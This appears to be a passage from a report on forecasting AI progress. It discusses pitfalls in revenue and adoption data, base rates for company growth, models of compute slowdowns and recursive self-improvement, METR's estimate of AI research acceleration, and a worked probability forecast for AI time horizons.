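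Counts of paying users can mislead in a similar way. OpenAI reported over 50 million consumer subscribers in February 2026 and over 100 million paying users in December, but only the December figure includes business accounts. OpenAI already had more than 9 million of those in February, so on the same definition the number grew by a factor of about 1.7 rather than doubling.

The Bass model also fits these figures only loosely. It counts people who have ever adopted a product, a number that can't fall, whereas the number of weekly users can fall as people leave. A chart of one product gives little information about AI use as a whole, since people who leave ChatGPT may have moved to a competitor.

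### A new question in the Census survey

The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI. About 10% said yes to its old question. In late 2025 it introduced a broader question, to which about 18% said yes, and by July 2026 that share had risen to 22%.

Joining the two series produces a jump from 10% to 18% that never happened and comes only from the change in the question. On the joined series, the share rises from 10% to 22% in eight months. At that rate it doubles about every seven months, and half of US firms would be using AI by spring 2027. On the new question alone, the doubling time is about 28 months, and the share would reach half in spring 2029 (own calculation, ignoring the ceiling of 100%).

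Some chart authors repair such a break by multiplying the old series by the ratio of the two answers, here 1.8. This assumes the ratio was the same in earlier years, when firms may have used AI for different things. Drawing two separate lines and calculating growth rates only within each is safer. Neither line measures how much a firm uses AI, since a firm that occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot counts the same as one whose programmers use agents all day.

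### Run rates, half-years and annual totals

AI companies often report annualized revenue, or run rate, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a growing company this is higher than the revenue of the past year. If revenue grows steadily by a factor of g a year,

revenue of the past twelve months = run rate × (1 − 1/g) / ln g

Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) found that revenue grew 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, the past year's revenue is only 59% of the current run rate. OpenAI's run rate reached $13 billion in August 2025. Its revenue for all of 2025 was also about $13 billion, but by December the run rate was on track to pass $20 billion. A chart that mixes the two measures can show several months of false growth or hide real growth.

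The length of the period a revenue figure covers also matters. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, gives a sum from the company's stock-market filing without saying what period it covers. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Anthropic earned it in the first six months of 2026. Plotting it as a full year's revenue would show the company earning at half its actual rate.

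### How fast large companies have grown

Company growth has good base rates, because public companies have published their sales for decades. *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, 2016), a report for the bank Credit Suisse, covers the world's 1,000 largest companies by market value in each year since 1950, including those that no longer exist. The table shows how many raised their sales by more than 45% a year after inflation, grouped by their initial size.

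| Starting sales | Over 1 year | Over 3 years | Over 5 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $325 million | 15.1% | 11.3% | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| $4.5–7 billion | 3.8% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Over $50 billion | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Fast growth is rarer among larger companies and over longer periods. These rates slightly overstate how common it is, because the ten-year column includes only companies that survived for ten years, and about half of public companies don't last that long after listing.

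Mauboussin's example is Tesla. In 2015 its chief executive, Elon Musk, hoped to raise sales by 50% a year for a decade from about $6 billion. No company of that size had managed even 35%. Musk's goal implied sales of about $350 billion by 2025 (own calculation). Tesla became one of the fastest-growing large companies on record but reached less than a third of that.

*OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* (Epoch AI, October 2025) made a similar comparison for OpenAI, which expected its revenue to rise from $13 billion in 2025 to about $100 billion in 2028. Epoch AI found seven US companies in fifty years whose revenue had grown from about $10 billion to $100 billion in a decade or so. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years, and the median growth rate of the seven was 1.3x a year. Outside the United States, TikTok's owner ByteDance took five years.

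The closest precedent was the chipmaker Nvidia, which more than doubled its revenue two years in a row from a base of about $28 billion. Epoch AI found only two other companies whose revenue had more than doubled in a year from over $10 billion. The drugmaker Gilead did it with a new hepatitis C treatment, and Cheniere Energy did it during a spike in gas prices. Both companies' revenue leveled off and then fell within two years. Epoch AI searched largely by asking AI models and checking some of the answers by hand, so it may have missed cases.

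*Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) uses a fuller database to assess OpenAI's longer revenue forecast. Growing from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029 requires growth of 108% a year. In 18,897 five-year periods since 1950, no US public company with starting sales of $2–5 billion had grown that fast.

Mauboussin and Callahan replace the zero with a small probability, because something that has never happened can still happen. One common rule, 3 divided by the number of cases, gives 0.016%. That is probably too low, because the periods overlap and come from only 2,229 companies. Dividing 3 by the number of companies instead gives 0.13% (own calculation). Mauboussin and Callahan would also raise the estimate because people took up ChatGPT unusually fast and OpenAI's sales grew by about 250% in 2025. They caution that many users don't pay, and that growth rates vary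 less as companies get larger.

### How AI revenue has grown since

OpenAI's revenue has so far grown roughly as the company projected. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting firm, put OpenAI's annual run rate at about $25 billion in a June 2026 update, and OpenAI's chief financial officer has since said that the company brings in $10 billion a quarter, according to Mediasat. These figures suggest revenue of about $31 billion for 2026, or 2.4 times the previous year's, compared with the 2.3 times that OpenAI projected. FutureSearch had forecast a run rate of $39 billion by mid-2027, with an 80% interval from $11 billion to $70 billion. At $10 billion a quarter, OpenAI reached the $39 billion rate at least half a year early.

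It can be hard to tell whether a company has met its projections. When the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had fallen short, the investor Gene Munster told Fortune (2026) that the story did not make clear whether the company had missed its actual projections or more ambitious stretch targets.

Anthropic has grown much faster. The 2026 figures in the table are this report's own estimates. They assume that Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue matches the $17 billion that Mediasat reports for the latest quarter, and that OpenAI earned about $11 billion in the first half of the year and $20 billion in the second.

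| Revenue in billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 3.7 | 13 | 31 |
| Anthropic | 0.04 | 0.39 | 4.6 | 50 |
| Both | 1.0 | 4.1 | 17.6 | 81 |
| Growth of the total | | 3.9 times | 4.3 times | 4.6 times |

A chart of OpenAI alone shows growth slowing from 3.7 times a year to 2.4. A chart of the two companies combined shows no slowdown, because the second company's growth offset OpenAI's slowdown. An industry forecast should use data from the whole industry, and these totals still leave out Google and others.

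Anthropic's revenue grew from $4.6 billion to about $50 billion in one year, faster than any other company in Epoch AI's comparison that started from a similar size. If it doubles in 2027, Anthropic will have gone from under $10 billion to $100 billion in two years, which took Tesla and Meta seven years.

Base rates still apply to Anthropic's future growth. Mauboussin and Callahan found that growth of 108% a year over five years was unprecedented. Anthropic could reach that five-year rate even if it grew by just 37% a year from 2026 to 2030 (own calculation). But in *The Base Rate Book*, no company with sales above $50 billion grew by more than 35% a year for five years, and only about 0.4% did so for three.

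### Extending revenue to the whole economy

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project described a very simple forecast in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, their revenue would reach $100 trillion a year, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

The arithmetic is right. Going from $20 billion to $100 trillion is a factor of 5,000, which takes ln 5,000 / ln 4.1 = 6.0 years at growth of 4.1 times a year. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives last year's world output as $118 trillion, so $100 trillion is about 85% of it. The comparison is loose, because a company's revenue includes what it pays its suppliers, while GDP counts only the value added at each step.

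The date depends mostly on the growth rate (own calculations from the end of 2025):

| Yearly growth | Source of the rate | $100 trillion reached |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 times | AI Futures Project | End of 2031 |
| 3.2 times | OpenAI, 2024–2025 | Spring 2033 |
| 2 times | Illustration | Spring 2038 |
| 1.3 times | Median of Epoch AI's seven companies | 2058 |

The forecasters admit there is "something silly" about their forecast, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually leveled off. They also say that revenue trends change all the time and that nobody knows what level of revenue would count as AGI. They give the method some weight but prefer to extrapolate capabilities. Daniel Kokotajlo trusts the revenue method less than the group's main model.

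He also said in advance that revenue growth of four times or more in 2026 would be evidence for shorter timelines, and growth of two times or less would be evidence for longer ones. On the estimates above, the two largest companies' combined revenue grew 4.6 times, which meets the first condition. But OpenAI and Anthropic now earn about $27 billion a quarter, or $108 billion a year, and restarting the 4.1-fold line from that level in August 2026 brings the crossing forward by only about half a year, to mid-2031 (own calculation).

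### Erdil's case for slower growth

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, also starts from revenue but reaches a much later date. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, asked when AI would be able to do all the work that people can do remotely. His argument runs as follows:

1. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs that they could do from home. Scaled up to the world, with a reduction for countries that have fewer such jobs, the figure is about $20 trillion. AI revenue of that size would suggest that AI was doing this work.
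2. Nvidia's revenue is the best trend to extend, because the company publishes quarterly accounts and sells chips to most of the industry. If it kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years.
3. It probably won't, because growth this fast usually slows. From early 2023 to early 2025, Nvidia's revenue rose by a steady $20 billion (annualized) each quarter, which is linear growth.
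4. The most plausible path is between linear and exponential, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

His historical example is the internet. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Adjusted for inflation, it has doubled at most twice since 2000.

Erdil thinks his conclusion holds even if the 30% figure is wrong, because any slowdown would stretch timelines to several decades. This can be checked using Nvidia's revenue, which was about $130 billion a year when he wrote, a little over seven doublings short of $20 trillion. The table shows how long seven doublings take if the first one takes a year (own calculation).

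| Fall in the growth rate per doubling | Years for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None (exponential) | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 30% | 26 |
| 50% (linear) | 127 |

The total therefore reaches 20 years only if the growth rate falls by about a quarter with each doubling. A fall of 10% adds just three years. Erdil's conclusion depends on his figure of 30% much more than he acknowledges.

He supports his date with a separate estimate based on computing power. He expects AI to need, at first, at least as much computation as the human brains it replaces. If chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on them, then in 20 years data centers would have about ten times the computing power of all human brains. His median for the full automation of remote work is therefore about 20 years, and he gives it a 30% chance of happening within ten.

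AI companies' revenue growth hasn't yet slowed as he expected. Under his rule, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which grew 4.3-fold in 2025, would grow about threefold in 2026 (own calculation), compared with the estimated 4.6-fold. One year is weak evidence against a two-decade forecast, and the internet companies grew for ten years before they slowed.

### Whether AI has a market ceiling

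The AI Futures Project responds to the historical examples by saying that AI may be the exception, "because in principle AI can do everything". A search engine or a car company runs out of customers who want its product. A system that could do most kinds of work would compete for all the money that employers now spend on wages, and if it also made the economy grow, the limit on its revenue would rise.

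Erdil accepts much of this. He thinks broad automation could cause explosive economic growth, but only after AI has taken over a large part of the economy, so he doesn't expect that growth to keep the trend going before then. The two sides disagree about whether AI can speed up its own development while people still do most other work.

The reply is sound for an AI that can do most work, but revenue growth so far doesn't show that such an AI is coming. Revenue from present systems has a lower limit, which Epoch AI roughly estimated for OpenAI at $220 billion a year, about twice what OpenAI and Anthropic now earn together. The estimate assumes that current and near-term products make remote-capable work 10% more productive and that OpenAI collects a tenth of the gain. Revenue can go far beyond that figure if the products improve or if sellers keep more of the value. In Bass model terms, m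 rises as AI improves, so extending the revenue line to $100 trillion assumes the very capabilities that the line is supposed to predict.

Revenue could also lag behind capability. Competition may force AI companies to charge much less than the wages they replace. If they collected only a tenth of Erdil's $20 trillion, AI could be doing all remote work with revenue of $2 trillion. The AI Futures Project's line reaches $2 trillion in spring 2029, more than a year and a half before it reaches $20 trillion (own calculation).

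## Combining the trend, its causes and the base rate in one forecast

In a base rate, AI is one trend among many, but forecasters also know something about what drives AI progress, including how fast companies buy chips, how quickly algorithms improve and how much AI now helps with AI research. They disagree about whether using this knowledge produces better forecasts than only extending the curve, and about whether a curve without an explanation is of any use for forecasting.

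### Does a trend count without an explanation?

Some forecasters trust the curve more than any account of its causes. They argue that people who explain a trend list the causes they can see, ask how each could run out, and conclude that growth will soon slow. These lists leave out unnoticed causes and substitutes that haven't been invented yet. The visible causes often have a more general cause behind them, such as the money to be made from further progress, which leads people to look for a new method when the old one stops working.

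Trends in computing have sometimes continued past an apparent limit. When clock speeds stopped rising in 2004, chip makers added processor cores to keep improving performance. Carey argued in 2018 that AI training compute could not keep growing much faster than Moore's law for many years, but it went on growing about fourfold a year.

But nothing guarantees that a substitute arrives on time. If progress is a chain of S-curves, the whole stays exponential only if each new method takes off just as the last one levels off. We can't tell from this argument how long the flat stretches last. AI research went through two "winters", usually dated 1974–1980 and 1987–2000. Defenders of the trend reply that the winters hardly show on a chart of chess performance. AI Impacts did find chess ratings unusually smooth, but it also found that tractor fuel efficiency stayed flat for 30 years.

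Fitting a ceiling to the data doesn't establish whether the curve will bend soon, because early estimates of a ceiling are so unstable. A forecaster with no firm view on whether the bend is near will change the forecast date whenever a new model falls slightly above or below the line. This instability is a reason to distrust a fitted S-curve, but it isn't evidence that exponential growth will continue.

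Defenders also claim that extrapolation has a good record, and the studies in the earlier sections suggest that this is truer of technologies than of national economies. Farmer and Lafond forecast 53 technologies without using any causal knowledge, and their errors grew with the length of the forecast roughly as their formula predicts. Pritchett and Summers found that fast national growth usually falls back towards the average. Anyone who extended Spain's earlier economic growth in 2009 would have been badly wrong about the next ten years. METR's chart of technical performance seems closer to the technologies, and a chart of revenue closer to the economies.

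The harshest critics think a trend is no evidence at all without an account of what causes it. Their examples are similar to Marcus's example of the growing baby. If a sandwich chain with $4 billion in sales kept growing by 15% a year, it would be larger than today's US economy in about 64 years (own calculation), but nobody takes that as a forecast.

That criticism goes too far. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts were more than guesses, because the size of their errors could be calculated in advance. The critics have a much stronger case when the threshold stands for something other than the plotted quantity. For example, AI revenue would also grow in an investment bubble or if companies sold useful but narrow products, so a revenue line can't show that general AI is on its way.

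It therefore seems sensible to start from the trend and depart from it only for a cause whose size and timing someone has at least tried to measure. Two causes meet that standard. Computing power may grow more slowly, and AI is giving more help to AI research.

### What happens if compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, split the growth of METR's time horizon into two parts:

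growth of horizon = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Growth here means the rate g in y₀ × e^(gt). The factor 0.454 means ten times as much effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have improved about 3.5-fold a year. If training compute grew fourfold a year, effective compute grew 14-fold, and 14^0.454 is 3.3, the yearly growth equivalent to METR's old doubling time of seven months. The match isn't independent confirmation, because the researchers derived the 3.5 from METR's trend. However, an earlier study of language models found a similar figure of about three.

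The researchers estimated the factor 0.454 from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share algorithms but differ in size, so differences in horizon should come from compute. On logarithmic axes, the points lay close to straight lines with a common slope over about four orders of magnitude, flattening slightly at the top. The researchers inferred most of these horizons from other benchmarks, and they don't regard two families as decisive.

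The effect of a slowdown depends on whether algorithms slow down too (own calculations):

| Case | Compute per year | Algorithms per year | Doubling time of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past trend | 4 times | 3.5 times | 7 months |
| Compute growth rate halves | 2 times | 3.5 times | 9 months |
| Both growth rates halve | 2 times | 1.9 times | 14 months |
| Compute stops growing | no growth | 3.5 times | 15 months |

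Whitfill and colleagues expect algorithmic progress to slow along with compute growth. They assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and that the compute available for experiments determines how fast they find them. In the long run, the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and the horizon are then proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if compute growth halves, the horizon takes twice as long to double. If the model also includes human researchers, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

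They applied this to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than on the plain trend. Delays are longest for distant thresholds because more of the progress toward them happens during the slow period. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays are much longer, and a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

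Compute growth depends in turn on what companies can spend. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold early in 2026. More revenue pays for more compute, so OpenAI's projection from 2025 may be out of date. But the supply of chips and power stations also limits how much compute companies can add.

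Training data could also become scarce, but forecasters have little evidence about this. Some researchers expect a shortage of good data to hold AI back, while others find that most algorithmic improvements come from getting more out of the same data.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The compute model leaves out feedback. By assuming that only compute limits the search for better algorithms, Whitfill and colleagues rule out a loop in which AI researchers speed up their own improvement, and they say so. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put that loop at the center. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The economists ask when progress would keep accelerating even if staff and compute stopped growing. In their model, it does so if the loop's strength is above 1:

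strength = a × b × c

- a is the return to research, meaning the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.
- b is the increase in research effort from a given gain in AI capability.
- c is the gain in capability from a given improvement in algorithms.

If capability is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the strength reaches 1 when each extra point makes AI research 15% more productive. A rough calculation from engineers' reports puts the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. That implies a strength of about 0.6, so acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, though Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has been rising.

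A feedback loop with a strength of 0.6 would eventually make progress in algorithms at least 2.5 times as fast as without the loop, provided that staff and compute kept growing (own calculation, with constant strength). Each improvement leads to another 60% as large, which leads to another 60% as large again, and the sum is 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times the original improvement. If staff and compute stopped growing, progress would gradually fade.

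The full effect takes time, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the delay before a better model makes research more productive as a separate quantity. With a strength of 0.6, growth after two years would reach 2.3 times its original rate if the delay is six months, and 2.0 times if it is one year (own calculation).

The speed-up could also be temporary. If a program uses 50% of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed. Once AI has improved the parts it is good at, the remaining parts limit further progress. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a narrow acceleration, in which AI improves rapidly at algorithms research but not at most other work. METR's chart might then rise steeply while the economy changed much less.

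Most of the measured evidence on feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that the company's pace had nearly doubled. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the researchers as confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the cause. They tentatively attribute about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though Lorica says other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

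This finding is evidence against a strict link between compute and progress. It doesn't refute the link, because METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute, and compute for experiments could have grown faster.

The size of the speed-up is much less certain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR also warned, as Infobae reports, that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the present look faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the company's heavy redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but feared that the details would show other developers how to go faster.

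Individual workers report larger gains. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had put little effort into them and because one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to a whole company. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had raised the value of their work. The workers estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group.

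Kwa (2026) reasoned from output instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and he concluded that coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher achieves. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him.

These figures are all uncertain, but they all suggest a feedback effect that is already noticeable. Kwa and colleagues predicted something similar in 2025. They thought substantial automation of AI research was likely once horizons reached tens of hours.

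### How the AI Futures model joins the parts

The AI Futures Project combines these causes with METR's trend in a single simulation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes the version of December 2025. The forecasters start by extending METR's line and guessing the time horizon at which an AI could replace a company's entire coding staff. They call such a system an Automated Coder. Then they bend the line in three ways:

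- Slower growth in compute, staff and other inputs bends it downward.
- AI's help with AI research bends it upward.
- Doublings may get easier at long horizons, which also bends it upward. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so the forecasters think the curve must eventually shoot up.

After coding, the simulation models research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. Automating coding lets a company run experiments faster, but the supply of compute soon limits that gain. With better taste, the company learns more from each experiment. Whether progress then explodes depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

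The forecasters run the simulation many times with different settings. Only some of these come from data, and the rest are guesses. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, used settings that gave a median date of late 2030 for full coding automation. His own forecast was later, mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and for data shortages. His 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085. He also gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of coding automation, and a 60% chance within three years.

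The December version forecast full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model did. This shift came more from a change in how the forecasters modeled AI's help with research than from new measurements. They now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

METR's study of Anthropic, published eleven months later, bears directly on that assumption. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Lifland's dates are from December 2025 and should not be read as a current forecast. If METR's estimate of about 2 times is right, they are probably too late, unless his model already included a speed-up of that size by now.

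### A worked forecast for December 2028

Suppose the question is whether the best model's 50% time horizon will reach 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work, by December 2028. From 16 hours in May 2026, that takes just under six doublings. At a doubling time of four months, the horizon gets there in May 2028, and at seven months in November 2029. Any doubling time up to 5.2 months is fast enough. (The figures in this example are own calculations, and the weights are judgments.)

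For models released since 2023, METR estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months on the January 2026 suite and 5.4 months on the older suite, one below and one above 5.2 months. The example gives 70% weight to a current doubling time of four months and 30% to one of seven months. Epoch AI's tests and the Anthropic study support the faster pace. The slower pace gets some weight because most human times for the longest tasks are estimates, and a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning may have caused part of the recent speed.

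**How long the fast pace lasts.** Under the median version of the Lindy rule, the chance that the fast pace lasts from December 2026 until May 2028 is 83% if the trend is seven years old. The chance is 65% if the trend began in April 2024 and is only 2.7 years old. The example uses 2.7 years because progress changed pace in 2024.

The horizon could still reach 1,000 hours in time after some breaks in the trend. If the doubling time goes back to seven months, the fast pace has to last only until July 2027, because the slower pace would be enough from there. If the horizon plateaus, the fast pace has to last until May 2028. An acceleration would bring the date forward. If 60% of breaks are slowdowns to the seven-month pace, 20% are plateaus and 20% are accelerations, the chance of reaching 1,000 hours in time, starting from the fast pace, is 82%.

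**Acceleration from the slow pace.** If horizons now double every seven months, the doubling time must fall to four months by about the end of September 2027 for them to reach 1,000 hours in time. For a seven-year-old trend, the Lindy rule gives a 10% chance of any change by then. AI's growing role in research makes an acceleration more likely than the rule implies, so the example uses 15%.

The forecast is then

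0.70 × 82% + 0.30 × 15% = 62%

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| The trend is 7 years old, not 2.7 | 69% |
| Every break is a plateau | 50% |
| Chance of acceleration from the slow pace is 5% | 59% |
| Chance of acceleration from the slow pace is 40% | 69% |
| Weight on the fast pace is 50% | 48% |
| Weight on the fast pace is 90% | 75% |
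| The horizon in May 2026 was 32 hours, not 16 | 71% |
| The fast pace is 5.4 months, not 4 | 15% |

The present doubling time affects the forecast most by far. If the fast pace is the 5.4 months from METR's older suite, neither pace reaches 1,000 hours in time without an acceleration, and the forecast drops to 15%. That drop is too sharp, because a doubling time of 5.4 months would miss the deadline by only five or six weeks. A forecaster who used a range of doubling times would get a more gradual drop. Still, a forecaster's time is better spent on the doubling time than on the age of the trend, which changes the forecast by only seven points.

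The causes of the trend affect the forecast mainly through when they change. If compute growth halves at the start of 2028 and the doubling time goes from four months to eight, the horizon still reaches 1,000 hours around October 2028. If the same slowdown comes at the start of 2027, the horizon is well short of 1,000 hours at that date.

Feedback from AI research would instead make the horizon grow faster. By Naam's rule of thumb, a speed-up of 1.4 to 1.9 times would shorten a four-month doubling time to between two and three months, and the horizon would then pass 1,000 hours in late 2027. That would matter a great deal for a forecast with an earlier deadline, but here it only raises the probability of an outcome that was already likely.

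A political decision could also slow progress. Anthropic's chief executive called in September for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. The Lindy rule covers such events only loosely, because it groups all possible causes of a slowdown together. A forecaster who expects a binding agreement should lower the 82% directly.

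### What to publish beside the chart

A reader can't reconstruct a calculation like this from a line and a shaded band. The forecaster should list the probability, the starting value, the doubling times with their weights, and the assumed chance of a break beside the chart. A table like the one above shows which of these a critic should challenge.

The forecaster also has to define the event so that others can later agree on whether it happened. At METR's pay rates, four human attempts at one 1,000-hour task would cost $200,000 to $400,000 (own calculation), so METR may never measure a 1,000-hour horizon directly. The forecaster should specify whether a lower bound or an extrapolated value counts, and which task suite and scoring rule apply.

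Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts because officials can't see from a single probability how their decisions would change it. In the worked example, the forecast stays at about 62% if compute growth halves at the start of 2028 but drops to about 15% if it halves at the start of 2027. The two conditional forecasts are more useful to someone considering limits on compute than the 62% alone.

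Forecasters should say in advance which observations would change their forecast. By May 2027, the four-month line reaches 128 hours and the seven-month line about 52. If METR then measures 60 hours for the best model, the weight on the fast pace falls from 70% to about 20%, and the forecast falls from 62% to about 28%. A result of 130 hours would raise the forecast above 80% (own calculations, treating METR's usual error of a factor of two either way as a 95% interval). The test works only if METR has enough tasks of that length by then.

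Evidence about causes can arrive before the next reliable point on the chart. A cut in the large companies' spending plans would be a reason to expect slower growth a year or two later. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider longer timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. If the gain in research productivity per index point rose from 9% to 15%, the forecaster would have to replace the exponential curve with a superexponential one, because progress could then keep accelerating without further growth in staff or compute.
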